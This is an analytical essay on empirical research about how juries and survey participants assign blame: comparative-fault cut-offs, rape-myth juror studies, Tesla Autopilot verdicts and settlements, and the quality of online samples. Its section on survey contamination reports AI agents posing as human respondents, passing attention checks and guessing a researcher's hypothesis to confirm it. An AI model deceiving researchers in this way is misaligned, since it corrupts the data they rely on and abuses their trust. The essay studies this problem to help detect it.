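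MacCoun's argument is strongest for mock juries whose members listen to evidence and discuss it. Bornstein and McCabe report that their mock jurors took the task seriously and that discussions could become heated. Somebody who earns 50 cents for reading a crash story online may not be as engaged. The lack of a theory also does not prove that differences in kind never occur. In the plagiarism study, mitigating testimony influenced only people who thought their decision might count, although this was a single small experiment.

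### Real verdicts on either side of a cut-off

The obvious alternative is to study what real juries decide. Best and Donohue did this with 823 jury findings from surveys of US state courts in 2001 and 2005. Of these, 388 came from states with no cut-off on the victim's share of the fault, and 435 from states with a 51% bar. The percentages below show how often juries assigned the victim a share in each range:

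| Victim's share of fault | States without a cut-off | States with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 40–50% | 28.1% | 40.4% |
| 51–75% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| 76–100% | 9.0% | 3.4% |

Juries gave the victim more than half the fault in 21.9% of cases where the victim could still recover some damages, but in only 7.5% of cases where a cut-off meant the victim would get nothing. Best and Donohue conclude that jurors adjust their findings to avoid leaving a victim with nothing. Most of the states with a cut-off require or allow judges to explain it to the jury.

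The main alternative explanation is selection, because a cut-off discourages people who were mostly at fault from suing. If selection explained the entire difference, removing those weak claims should have increased the shares of victims in both lower fault ranges proportionally, from 50% to about 59% in the 0–39% range and from 28% to about 33% in the 40–50% range. Instead, the share in the lowest range barely changed, while the share in the 40–50% range rose to 40%. This pattern is consistent with jurors reducing some victims' assigned fault so that they could still recover damages.

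But selection probably matters too. Findings that the victim was 76–100% at fault were 62% less common in states with a cut-off, almost as large a drop as the 68% for findings of 51–75%. Jurors who want to help borderline victims have little reason to do the same for somebody who was 90% at fault.

The data cannot show how much each process contributes, because the cases were not randomly assigned to states. The states may also differ in the kinds of accidents that reach trial, the quality of the evidence or attitudes to lawsuits. MacCoun describes a similar problem with the finding that juries seem to award more against corporations than against individuals. He attributes this pattern to other differences between corporations and individuals that go along with wealth, rather than to a bias against rich defendants. The same problem would affect any comparison of verdicts against AI companies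 with verdicts against individual drivers or doctors.

Experiments can supply the random assignment that verdict data lack. Best and Donohue describe one in which Leibman, Bennett and Fetter told only some mock juries about a cut-off. The informed juries gave victims a somewhat smaller share of the fault, although the evidence for this was weak. They also awarded smaller damages, so victims ended up with about the same amount overall. Nguyen and colleagues' estimate for a 50% bar was under 5 points and indistinguishable from zero, while the difference between Best and Donohue's two groups of states was 14 points. The experiments and the verdicts point in the same direction, but their estimates of the effect's size differ. The results for damages may also differ, since Best and Donohue found no significant difference between awards in the two groups of states.

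Best and Donohue at least had court data. Many researchers use commercial verdict reports, which over-represent cases with large awards, according to *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*. Even the best archives usually contain few details about each case. A single famous verdict, such as the 2025 verdict against Tesla over an Autopilot crash, is even weaker evidence of how often such claims succeed.

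### Asking real jurors about rape cases

Researchers can also question jurors after a trial. In Britain, this has led to a heated dispute over whether jurors believe rape myths. These are false beliefs, such as about how a genuine victim would behave, that prevent people from judging an accusation properly.

Cheryl Thomas of University College London surveyed 771 people from 65 juries in England and Wales after they had finished their service. She concluded that "hardly any jurors believe" widespread myths about rape. Fiona Leverick's review of mock-jury studies found overwhelming evidence that jurors do believe them. The Scottish government relied on that review when it proposed a pilot of rape trials without juries, which it later dropped.

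Ross points out that much of the evidence in Leverick's review was unrealistic. The review cited 29 quantitative studies on whether people who accept rape myths blame victims more, and 28 of them found a link. None included deliberation or a realistic re-enactment of a trial. Of 28 studies on whether such people are more reluctant to convict, 25 found a link, but only two included deliberation. Waiton (2024), in *What do we know about 'rape myth' research*, also criticises the methods of this research, including the questionnaires that measure belief in the myths.

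In one of the better simulations, funded by the Scottish government, mock jurors watched an hour-long video of a trial and then deliberated. Some brought up rape myths, but other jurors often challenged these. A questionnaire that people answer alone would record the myths but not how other jurors respond to them.

Thomas's survey was also limited because she could not ask jurors about their trials or deliberations. In *Myths about myths?* (2023), Daly, Smith and colleagues, including Leverick, object that some of her questions were ambiguous and that she confused abstract beliefs with beliefs that people apply to a case. They also reject her sharp distinction between "real" jurors and other research participants. Thomas defends it by pointing out that mock jurors volunteer, while 87% of the real jurors she surveyed would have preferred not to be called. According to *Still wrong*, a letter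 in Scottish Legal News, research with New Zealanders who had sat on rape juries supported the mock-jury findings rather than Thomas's.

Both sides may have measured something real. A juror can reject the statement that genuine victims always report a rape immediately and still hold a particular woman's delay against her. Similarly, someone could agree that companies should answer for their AI systems and still blame the nurse in a story about one patient's death. Neither a general survey nor an invented case shows how often such beliefs change a real verdict.

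Ross proposes sending mock juries to real trials again, as the Oxford researchers did. Courts could recruit people who were summoned for jury service but not needed, which would reduce the problem of relying on volunteers. Researchers could also vary what each mock jury hears. At a trial over a missed brain bleed, for example, one jury could hear testimony about the AI's error rate while another left the courtroom. Both would see the same scan and hear all the other expert testimony, so comparing them would test whether the error rate still mattered to people who knew the rest of the case.

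Each trial would have only one or two shadow juries, so researchers would need many trials to estimate the size of an effect, and trials over harm from AI are still rare. Shadow jurors would also know that their verdict would not affect the case. Ross accepts this limitation and recommends combining his method with others, including research on the deliberations of real juries if governments ever allow it.

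## What real verdicts and settlements over Autopilot show

Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot have led to a few jury trials. One closely resembles the missed interventions in Awad and Levine's experiments, because the car was steering, the driver was supposed to be watching, and neither braked. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which owes about $243 million unless it wins its appeal.

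### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in the dark. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

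McGee admitted his part at once, telling the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records that he also accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and had known it was his job to react to stop signs. In the three months he had owned the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

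The order also described evidence against the car, which detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. McGee knew that the car would not stop at signs but testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

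### The case against the company

McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then took Tesla to trial. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, notes that the trial concerned only strict liability. The jury therefore had to decide whether a defect in the car's design or warnings had helped cause the crash.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) listed the three design faults that the victims' lawyers had alleged:

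- Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual said that its steering was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- The car checked whether the driver was paying attention by sensing hands on the wheel, without a camera.
- Automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was off the road.

Tesla replied that no car in 2019 had all the missing features and that none could have prevented the crash. The argument about causation had weak points too. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and the victims' experts conceded before the trial that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

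The marketing evidence concerned what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Tesla had said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although it had staged parts of the footage. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. But in a German survey that Tesla commissioned, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements. He had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

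These details come from a pre-trial order, so the jurors may not have heard all of them. They certainly heard some, because Tesla complained in its motion that Musk's statements, evidence about other crashes and accusations about missing crash data prejudiced the jury. The judge, Beth Bloom, had rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But in October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' side did not exist.

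### How the award adds up

The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla owes only its 33% share of these sums. The jury also imposed punitive damages on Tesla alone.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
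| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The division of fault, which blame experiments come closest to measuring, therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owes. Moving one percentage point of fault from McGee to Tesla would have added $1.29 million. The rest depended on whether Tesla deserved punishment, which participants in the driving experiments were not asked.

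Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. She refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that she found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that Florida law does not require manufacturers to add features that ordinary consumers would not expect. They also warn that emergency braking for objects outside the lane could make cars brake for nonexistent threats. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending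 in August 2026.

The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, and Tesla argues that the facts were materially the same. If the Eleventh Circuit lets some punitive damages stand, it could still cap them at three times the compensation Tesla owes, which Tesla and the states say Florida law requires. Tesla's total would then fall to about $170 million. The division of fault would also matter more, because each percentage point assigned to Tesla would add $5.16 million to that total instead of $1.29 million.

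### Comparing the verdict with blame ratings

Awad and Levine had warned that juries might fail to regulate the safety of shared-control cars, because people blame the machine less when a human has also made a mistake. They suggested that federal law might have to regulate it instead. McGee's admissions gave the jury an easy reason to clear Tesla. The jurors assigned him twice as much fault as Tesla, but they also held Tesla liable and awarded punitive damages against it. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* had suggested that jurors might be more willing to blame the designers of a system marketed as ushering in an autonomous future.

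The verdict and the experiment both put more blame on the human, but the numbers are hard to compare. One way to turn two blame ratings into shares is to divide each by their sum. In the sample that Awad and Levine's team matched to the US population, this gives the human about 51% and the machine 49%, far from the verdict's 67% and 33%. In their Study 2, the human's share is about 57%. Beckers and colleagues' participants rated an Autopilot-style driver about 56 points above the manufacturer, which on a 100-point scale means a share of at least 69% for the driver. A researcher could therefore make the verdict look harsh or lenient towards Tesla by choosing a different experiment.

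The conversion itself is also misleading. Suppose a juror rates McGee 90 for blame and Tesla 80, because she thinks both behaved terribly. Her ratings convert to 53% and 47%. To get 67% and 33%, she would have to lower Tesla's rating to 45, even if her opinion of Tesla had not changed. The same gap between ratings can also produce very different shares:

| Driver's rating | Company's rating | Gap | Converted shares |
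|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73 | 17 points | 55% and 45% |
| 60 | 43 | 17 points | 58% and 42% |
| 34 | 17 | 17 points | 67% and 33% |

The converted share depends on how high people's ratings are overall, which may reflect how they use the scale or how upsetting they find the story. A juror filling out a verdict form has to compare the parties directly, and she might not do it by dividing her blame for one party by her total blame for both.

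The jury also judged different conduct. The machine's fault in the experiments was a single failure to avoid a pedestrian, while Tesla's fault in court could include decisions it had made years earlier about where Autopilot would work, how the car would check on drivers and what to tell customers. Awad and Levine's stories contained no marketing evidence and nothing like McGee's 23 strikeouts. The strikeouts could have influenced the jury in both directions, because McGee kept ignoring warnings, but Tesla's own records showed the misuse and its system kept letting him use Autopilot again.

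A better comparison would give mock jurors a summary of McGee's crash, with Musk's statements included in a random half of the summaries, and ask them to divide the fault in percentages. This would measure how much the marketing evidence raises the share they assign to Tesla. It would still leave out jury deliberation and the effect of McGee's settlement, which meant he was not a defendant. Tesla could blame him without his lawyers there to respond, although the victims' lawyers had a strong financial reason to keep his share down.

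### Two trials that Tesla won

The Benavides verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, but two California state juries had already found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

In the first case, Justine Hsu sued after her Model S swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street while Autopilot was on. Tesla argued that its manual warned drivers not to use the system on city streets. The jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely and awarded her nothing.

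The second case involved a Model 3 that left a highway at about 65 miles per hour and hit a palm tree, killing its owner, Micah Lee, and badly injuring his two passengers. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on. The jurors decided by nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

A jury that finds no defect has no reason to divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer, so it may reject a claim against a company it considers partly to blame. These two verdicts therefore do not show that the juries considered the drivers 100% at fault, and they provide no percentages to compare with McGee's 67%.

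Whether the victim was driving also matters. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness could reduce their compensation only if part of the bill was assigned to him. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would get nothing, even if the jury found Tesla 33% at fault. A lawyer choosing cases would therefore prefer an injured pedestrian to an equally injured driver, whatever jurors think of Tesla.

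### Cases that juries never heard

Tesla settled two prominent lawsuits in 2026. One concerned Johna Story, a 71-year-old who had stopped on an Arizona highway in 2023 to help direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Model Y using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, struck and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), which reported the settlement in July, describes her death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation.

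The other concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck parked across a California highway with its lights flashing. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" to be "plausibly misleading". Tesla settled less than two months before the trial was due to start on October 26.

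Researchers could have learned something from verdicts in both cases that the three trials did not show. Story was a bystander, like Benavides, but the sun glare raised questions about the system's cameras as well as the driver's attention. Mendoza Martinez was a driver whose hands, at least, were roughly where Tesla wanted them. A jury might have assigned Tesla a larger share of the fault than in Benavides, or might have found no defect. The terms of both settlements are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which side expected to win.

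### Why tried cases are unusual

George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), explain why such gaps can be misleading. A trial is expensive for both sides, so if they agree about what a jury would do, both can usually do better by settling. They go to trial when the victim's side rates its chances of winning much higher than the defendant does. Such disagreement is most likely in close cases, where the evidence supports either outcome.

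Suppose 100 crash victims each sue a carmaker for $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. A victim will accept any settlement worth at least the award she expects minus her trial costs. The company will pay up to the award it expects plus its trial costs.

| Victim's case | Her estimate of winning | Company's estimate | Least she accepts | Most it pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
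| Strong | 90% | 90% | $8 million | $10 million | Settlement |
| Close | 65% | 35% | $5.5 million | $4.5 million | Trial |
| Weak | 10% | 10% | $0 | $2 million | Settlement |

If 30 cases are strong, 20 are close and 50 are weak, only the 20 close ones reach a jury. Victims have a 50% chance of winning each of these, so they win about ten. Now suppose the company's cars become more dangerous, so that 60 cases are strong, 20 are close and 20 are weak. If every case went to trial, the victims' success rate would rise from 42% to 66%. But juries still hear only the 20 close cases and victims still win about half of them, so counting verdicts would not reveal the change.

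Priest and Klein's prediction of a 50% success rate at trial depends on both sides having similar stakes, but a carmaker often has more to lose. Suppose losing a trial would cost the company another $10 million through bad publicity and new lawsuits. In a close case, it would pay up to $8 million to avoid a trial and the victim would accept $5.5 million, so they would settle. The company would mostly go to trial when it was almost sure of winning, so it would have an excellent record in court even if many of its cars were defective.

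Tesla's two wins in 2023 are consistent with this pattern. Benavides looks more like a misjudgment by Tesla. Horvitz & Levy's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $243 Million in Fatal Autopilot Lawsuit* lists a Reuters headline reporting that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement. If Tesla cared only about the money and expected a loss to cost $243 million, rejecting the settlement made sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25%. It may instead have expected a much smaller award.

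Unequal information can also affect which cases are tried, because Tesla has the data from its cars and a victim's lawyer who cannot get it may misjudge what the case is worth. Losing Benavides may also have made Tesla more pessimistic about juries and therefore readier to settle later cases, including strong ones that it would previously have taken to trial. This might explain the two 2026 settlements, but so might the facts of those cases.

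### What a few verdicts can test

In August 2025, the Benavides jury held the maker of a driver-assistance system liable even though the driver admitted that he was not looking. One such verdict, even in an unusual case, is enough to disprove the claim that juries never do this. It also undermines the strongest version of Awad and Levine's warning, that juries will reliably excuse the company once they have a careless human to blame.

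Three trials are too few to show what juries usually do. Tesla lost one of them, but even if they had been a random draw from all Autopilot lawsuits, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of losing would run from about 1% to 91%. They weren't a random draw, and the interval doesn't include the error this adds. There is even less evidence on how juries divide fault, because only one of the three juries assigned percentages. McGee's larger share fits the finding that people blame the human more, but it would also fit a theory that people blame whoever behaved worse. McGee was speeding and searching for a phone, while the human driver in Awad and Levine's experiment had made the same mistake as the machine.

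The appeal could affect how informative the verdict is. If the Eleventh Circuit decides that Florida law does not allow liability on these facts, the verdict will still show that these jurors were willing to blame Tesla, but companies will have less reason to fear such blame. If the court instead orders a new trial without the evidence about Musk or other crashes, a second jury will judge the same crash with less evidence. If that jury assigned Tesla a much smaller share of the blame, it would suggest that the excluded evidence had influenced the first jury, although two juries can also disagree about identical evidence.

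## Who answers online surveys, and how much it changes the results

Most participants in blame experiments signed up to answer surveys for money, whereas courts summon jurors. This makes little difference to some findings but a lot to others. In Awad and Levine's research, the extra blame on the human fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 when the team moved from Mechanical Turk to a sample that a polling company matched to the US population.

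### Volunteers, matched volunteers and random invitations

| Pool | How people get in | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open opt-in panel, such as Mechanical Turk | They sign up and choose surveys, often first come, first served | People who would never take surveys for money |
| Matched opt-in panel, such as YouGov | They sign up, and the company selects a group that resembles the population in a few ways | The same people, although the group now has the right mix of, say, ages |
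| Probability panel, such as KnowledgePanel | The company picks phone numbers or addresses at random and invites people to join | People who decline |
| Jury | A court summons people from official lists, excuses some and lets lawyers remove others | Non-citizens, people with an excuse and people the lawyers reject |

For Awad and Levine's Study 5, YouGov interviewed 2,189 people and kept 2,000 who together resembled US adults in gender, age, race and education. Matching corrects only for the traits it uses, so a 70-year-old who takes online surveys may still be much more comfortable with software than other 70-year-olds. KnowledgePanel reduces this problem by giving internet access to people who lack it.

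Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples in June and July 2021, with about 5,000 adults in each. It then checked the answers to 28 questions, on topics such as voting, health and work, against high-quality government data. The opt-in samples' average error was twice that of the probability panels, even after Pew weighted every sample to look like the population.

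Awad and Levine call their YouGov sample nationally representative. But AAPOR, the US professional association for pollsters, has advised that claims of representativeness "should be avoided" for volunteer panels (quoted in Langer 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*).

A sample that looks more like the population may also answer less carefully. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* compares 13,053 people from nine sources. Samples with demographic quotas matched the population more closely, including in their attitudes, but their members were less attentive and honest, largely because more of them answered on phones. Two simple attention checks at the start improved the answers without making the samples less representative.

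Even a perfect sample of American adults would differ from a jury, because jurors come from one area. The jurors who divided the fault between George McGee and Tesla came from southern Florida. A lawyer preparing for that trial would have learned more from a survey of people there than from a national poll, which would be more useful to a legislator drafting a federal rule.

### The same crash story in two samples

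Participants in Studies 4 and 5 read the same news-style article about a missed intervention, in which both the human and the machine fail to save a pedestrian, and rated how much each was to blame. The averages below come from the team's statistical model.

| | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2019 | March 2019 |
| Source | Mechanical Turk | YouGov |
| Participants | 375 | 2,000 |
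| Median age | Not recorded | 49 |
| With a bachelor's degree | Not recorded | 30% |
| Average blame for the human | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| Average blame for the machine | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| Gap (standard error) | 10.7 (2.2) | 2.6 (0.9) |

The two gaps differ by 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 12.8 points. Because the samples are independent, the standard error of that difference is the square root of 2.2² + 0.9², or about 2.4. About two thirds of the difference arises because the YouGov participants blamed the machine more, and the rest because they blamed the human less.

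Chance is a poor explanation for this difference, because one this large would turn up about once in 2,000 attempts if the true gap were the same in both groups.

Small studies also tend to overstate effects when researchers publish only statistically significant results, because a small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. If the true gap on Mechanical Turk were 2.6 points, a study as precise as Study 4 would reach significance only with an estimate of at least 4.3 points. Significant estimates would average about 5.5 points, roughly twice the true gap. But the gap was 10.7 points in Study 4 and about 17 in Studies 1 and 2, all on Mechanical Turk, so this bias cannot explain much of the drop.

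The YouGov participants may have paid less attention. In Studies 1 to 3, the team excluded anyone who couldn't accurately copy out a 169-character paragraph, but it reports no such check for Study 4 or 5. If careless people click at random, their ratings average about 50 for both parties, which shrinks the gap between them. Random clicking could explain the whole drop in the gap from 10.7 to 2.6 only if about three quarters of the YouGov sample did it while everybody on Mechanical Turk read carefully. But the average ratings would then have been about 55 for the human and 53 for the machine, far below the actual 69 and 67.

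The results fit better with another kind of carelessness, in which someone in a hurry might give both drivers the same high score. That would shrink the gap between the drivers without pulling the averages towards 50. The team has published its raw data, so other researchers could count identical scores, but some people who gave them may sincerely have thought that both drivers failed equally.

The groups also differed in age and education. Study 4 recorded neither, but in the team's earlier Mechanical Turk studies the median age was 32 or 33, and 53 to 55% of participants had a degree. The share of graduates differs between the groups by about 25 percentage points. For education alone to produce the 8.2-point drop, the gap between blame for the human and blame for the machine would have to be about 33 points larger among graduates than among other people (8.2 divided by 0.25). Graduates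 would have to blame the human 25 points more than the machine, while everyone else blamed the machine 7 points more than the human. No demographic group in Study 5 had a gap close to 25 points.

Combinations of traits, or traits that nobody measured, could still matter. People who earn money on Mechanical Turk may know more about software, or may have judged many similar stories before. The two studies cannot separate such differences from careless answering. Both found a gap in the same direction, and in Study 5 the human got more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups reported. For the size of the gap among American adults, 2.6 points is the better starting estimate because it comes from a sample that is both larger and closer to the population.

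### Why effects often carry over

Studies 4 and 5 are a less typical pair than they might seem. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) repeated 20 survey experiments on Mechanical Turk and on national probability samples, and the effects in the two kinds of sample correlated at 0.75.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, studied 27 experiments that were each run on a national sample and on Mechanical Turk, with 101,745 responses. They compared the effects within groups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60. The effects in the two samples differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), while chance alone would produce about 5%. The two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. Of the 156 effects that were significant in the national samples, 118 were also significant on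 Mechanical Turk.

Effects could carry over between Mechanical Turk and another sample for two reasons. The treatments might affect nearly everyone equally, so that it does not matter who answers. Or they might affect people very differently, but in ways unrelated to who joins Mechanical Turk. To tell these apart, Coppock and colleagues checked whether the groups that reacted most strongly in one sample also did so in the other. Mostly they did not, and the groups' effects clustered around the average, which suggests that the apparent differences between groups were largely noise. The researchers concluded that the effects carried over because they varied little between people.

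The delivery robot story shows why this matters. One version says that an employee approved the robot's route, which raises the grocery chain's average blame by 15 points. Two invented populations could produce that result:

| | Same effect on everyone | Effect depends on experience |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI at work | 15 points | 25 points |
| Everyone else | 15 points | 5 points |
| Online panel, 70% use AI at work | 15 points | 19 points |
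| Jury pool, 30% use AI at work | 15 points | 11 points |

In the first population, the panel estimate is correct for the jury pool even though the two groups are so different. In the second, it overstates the effect by 8 points. If the sentence reduced the blame placed on the chain among people without AI experience, the panel estimate could even have the wrong direction.

Effects do vary between samples for some topics. When Krupnikov and Levine (2014) tested treatments that they expected to affect groups differently, the correlation between Mechanical Turk and YouGov results was only 0.41. Coppock and McClellan (2019) cite digital literacy as a trait that could make online volunteers unsuitable for testing a theory. Blame for machines could easily depend on digital literacy, because someone who has struggled with a driver-assistance system may judge a distracted driver differently from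 someone who has never used one.

The evidence on whether results carry over from one group of participants to another also covers only differences in who takes part. Coppock and colleagues kept the materials and questions the same, so their results cannot show whether a one-page story affects readers in the same way that a week of testimony affects jurors. Their experiments mostly tested influences on social and political attitudes, and all the participants were Americans answering online.

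Each of Awad and Levine's participants rated both parties, so the gap between human and machine blame is an opinion that the survey measured directly, like the answers in Pew's test, and not a treatment effect. The drop in a machine driver's score from 68 to 57.2 when a human replaces a machine as the monitor is a treatment effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions. There is more reason to expect this drop to hold in other samples than to expect the gap to. But Study 5 did not test the drop on a national sample, because it included no car with two machines.

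The same distinction applies to Bernstein's radiologist study. The 17-point increase in support for the patient when the AI found the bleed is an effect, while the 72.9% who sided with the patient is a level of opinion. Nguyen and colleagues found that 36% of participants gave an AI some fault, which is also a level, and all their participants had degrees.

### Careless people and machine-written answers

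People were filling in surveys dishonestly for money long before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found networks of people sharing tips on how to get into surveys. Much of the answering that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little English.

Participants who do not understand the robot story cannot react to the sentence about the employee. If they make up a fifth of the sample, an effect of 15 points among the others shrinks to 12 overall. Researchers can exclude them, most safely before assigning anyone to a version of the story. If one version is harder to follow, a comprehension test given after assignment removes more people from that group, and the remaining groups may no longer be alike. To guard against this, Tobia and colleagues checked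 that their results held without such exclusions.

Language models have made dishonest answers harder to spot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer to confirm it.

Researchers dispute how often AI respondents take online surveys, which is a separate question from what they can do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood conflated people who get help from a chatbot, AI agents that a person sends to one survey, and agents that operate within a panel on their own. They argue that nobody has shown agents of the last kind keeping up a false identity on a well-run panel. One co-author works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

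Three teams have tried to count machine-written answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs that people had used AI to write at least one answer in a survey about drones. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon and colleagues used a detection tool built by Prolific, which funded their work. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave participants on seven platforms five tests that AI agents usually fail, and gave the same tests to 211 people in person.

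| Source | What the researchers counted | Mechanical Turk | Other panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of using AI for a written answer | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Retraction Watch, on Gordon's study | Responses with text that a human probably did not write | About 16% | Under 1% (12 companies combined) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

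The percentages differ partly because the teams counted different things. Somebody who asks a chatbot to polish a sentence could count in the first row but not in the second. None of the teams knew for certain which online answers came from AI. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can check its tool. Zhang and colleagues have the best comparison because they also tested people in person, and 2.4% of those people failed. Prolific's 6% is not reliably higher than that. In all three studies, suspicious answers were by far the most common on Mechanical Turk.

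Awad and Levine collected their data between 2016 and 2019, before the public had capable chatbots, so this does not cast doubt on it. It matters for newer experiments, especially those that rely on written explanations. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places text-heavy tasks at the highest risk. A participant might set the blame slider honestly and then have a chatbot write the explanation.

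Random assignment spreads AI respondents evenly across the versions of a story, but they can still distort the measured effect. If 41% of answers came from agents that ignored the sentence about the employee, a true effect of 15 points would appear as about 9. If those agents instead guessed the hypothesis and reacted by 30 points, it would appear as about 21. If agents gave only 6% of answers, the two estimates would be about 14 and 16 points, close enough to the true effect to be usable, unlike the estimates at 41%.

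Suspicious answers have changed one result about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Participants on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the suspicious answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Such answers could skew this question unusually easily, because people who let AI take their surveys presumably approve of doing so. But those people may also be more forgiving of AI in a story about a crash.

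Researchers can sometimes prevent respondents from using AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use it and found no sign that any of them had. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made the answers worse.

Current rates may not last. The only agent that always passed Zhang and colleagues' tests had full knowledge of them, and running it cost about six times what the survey paid. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that freely available agents can now complete a survey for little more than the price of electricity. A hidden instruction caught these free agents every time, and their written answers differed clearly from people's. But no single test reliably caught all nine agents in the study, some of which were commercial.

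### Replacing jurors with simulations

If a language model can pass for a survey participant, researchers may want to survey the model instead of people. A law firm could describe 1,000 imaginary jurors to a model, have it answer as each of them, and test a dozen versions of an argument in an afternoon.

According to *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4*, earlier researchers found that language models could imitate the answers of many human subgroups. In one study, a model reproduced people's answers about as accurately as those people did themselves two weeks later. *Simulating Public Opinion*, however, describes a comparison of models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups that found large differences. These shrank only modestly when researchers told the model which group to imitate. Models imitate people better when the description includes attitudes and moral views as well as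 demographics.

A study by Rilla and colleagues provides an unintended test on a closely related topic. They gave nine AI agents imaginary ages and genders and had them take a survey about AI that 3,242 Americans had also taken. The agents' ratings, such as how much they trusted AI, were much closer to people's than the agents' written answers were. But the agents were instructed to pass as human, and a single average close to the human one is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate.

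Simulated jurors also need to disagree as much as real ones do. Critics cited in *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* worry that models reduce human diversity. If half of real jurors would give the cyclist 20% of the fault for looking at her phone, and half would give her 60%, a model that always answers 40% would match their average. But in a state where a plaintiff who is at least 51% at fault recovers nothing, half the real jurors would leave her with nothing, and none of the simulated ones would.

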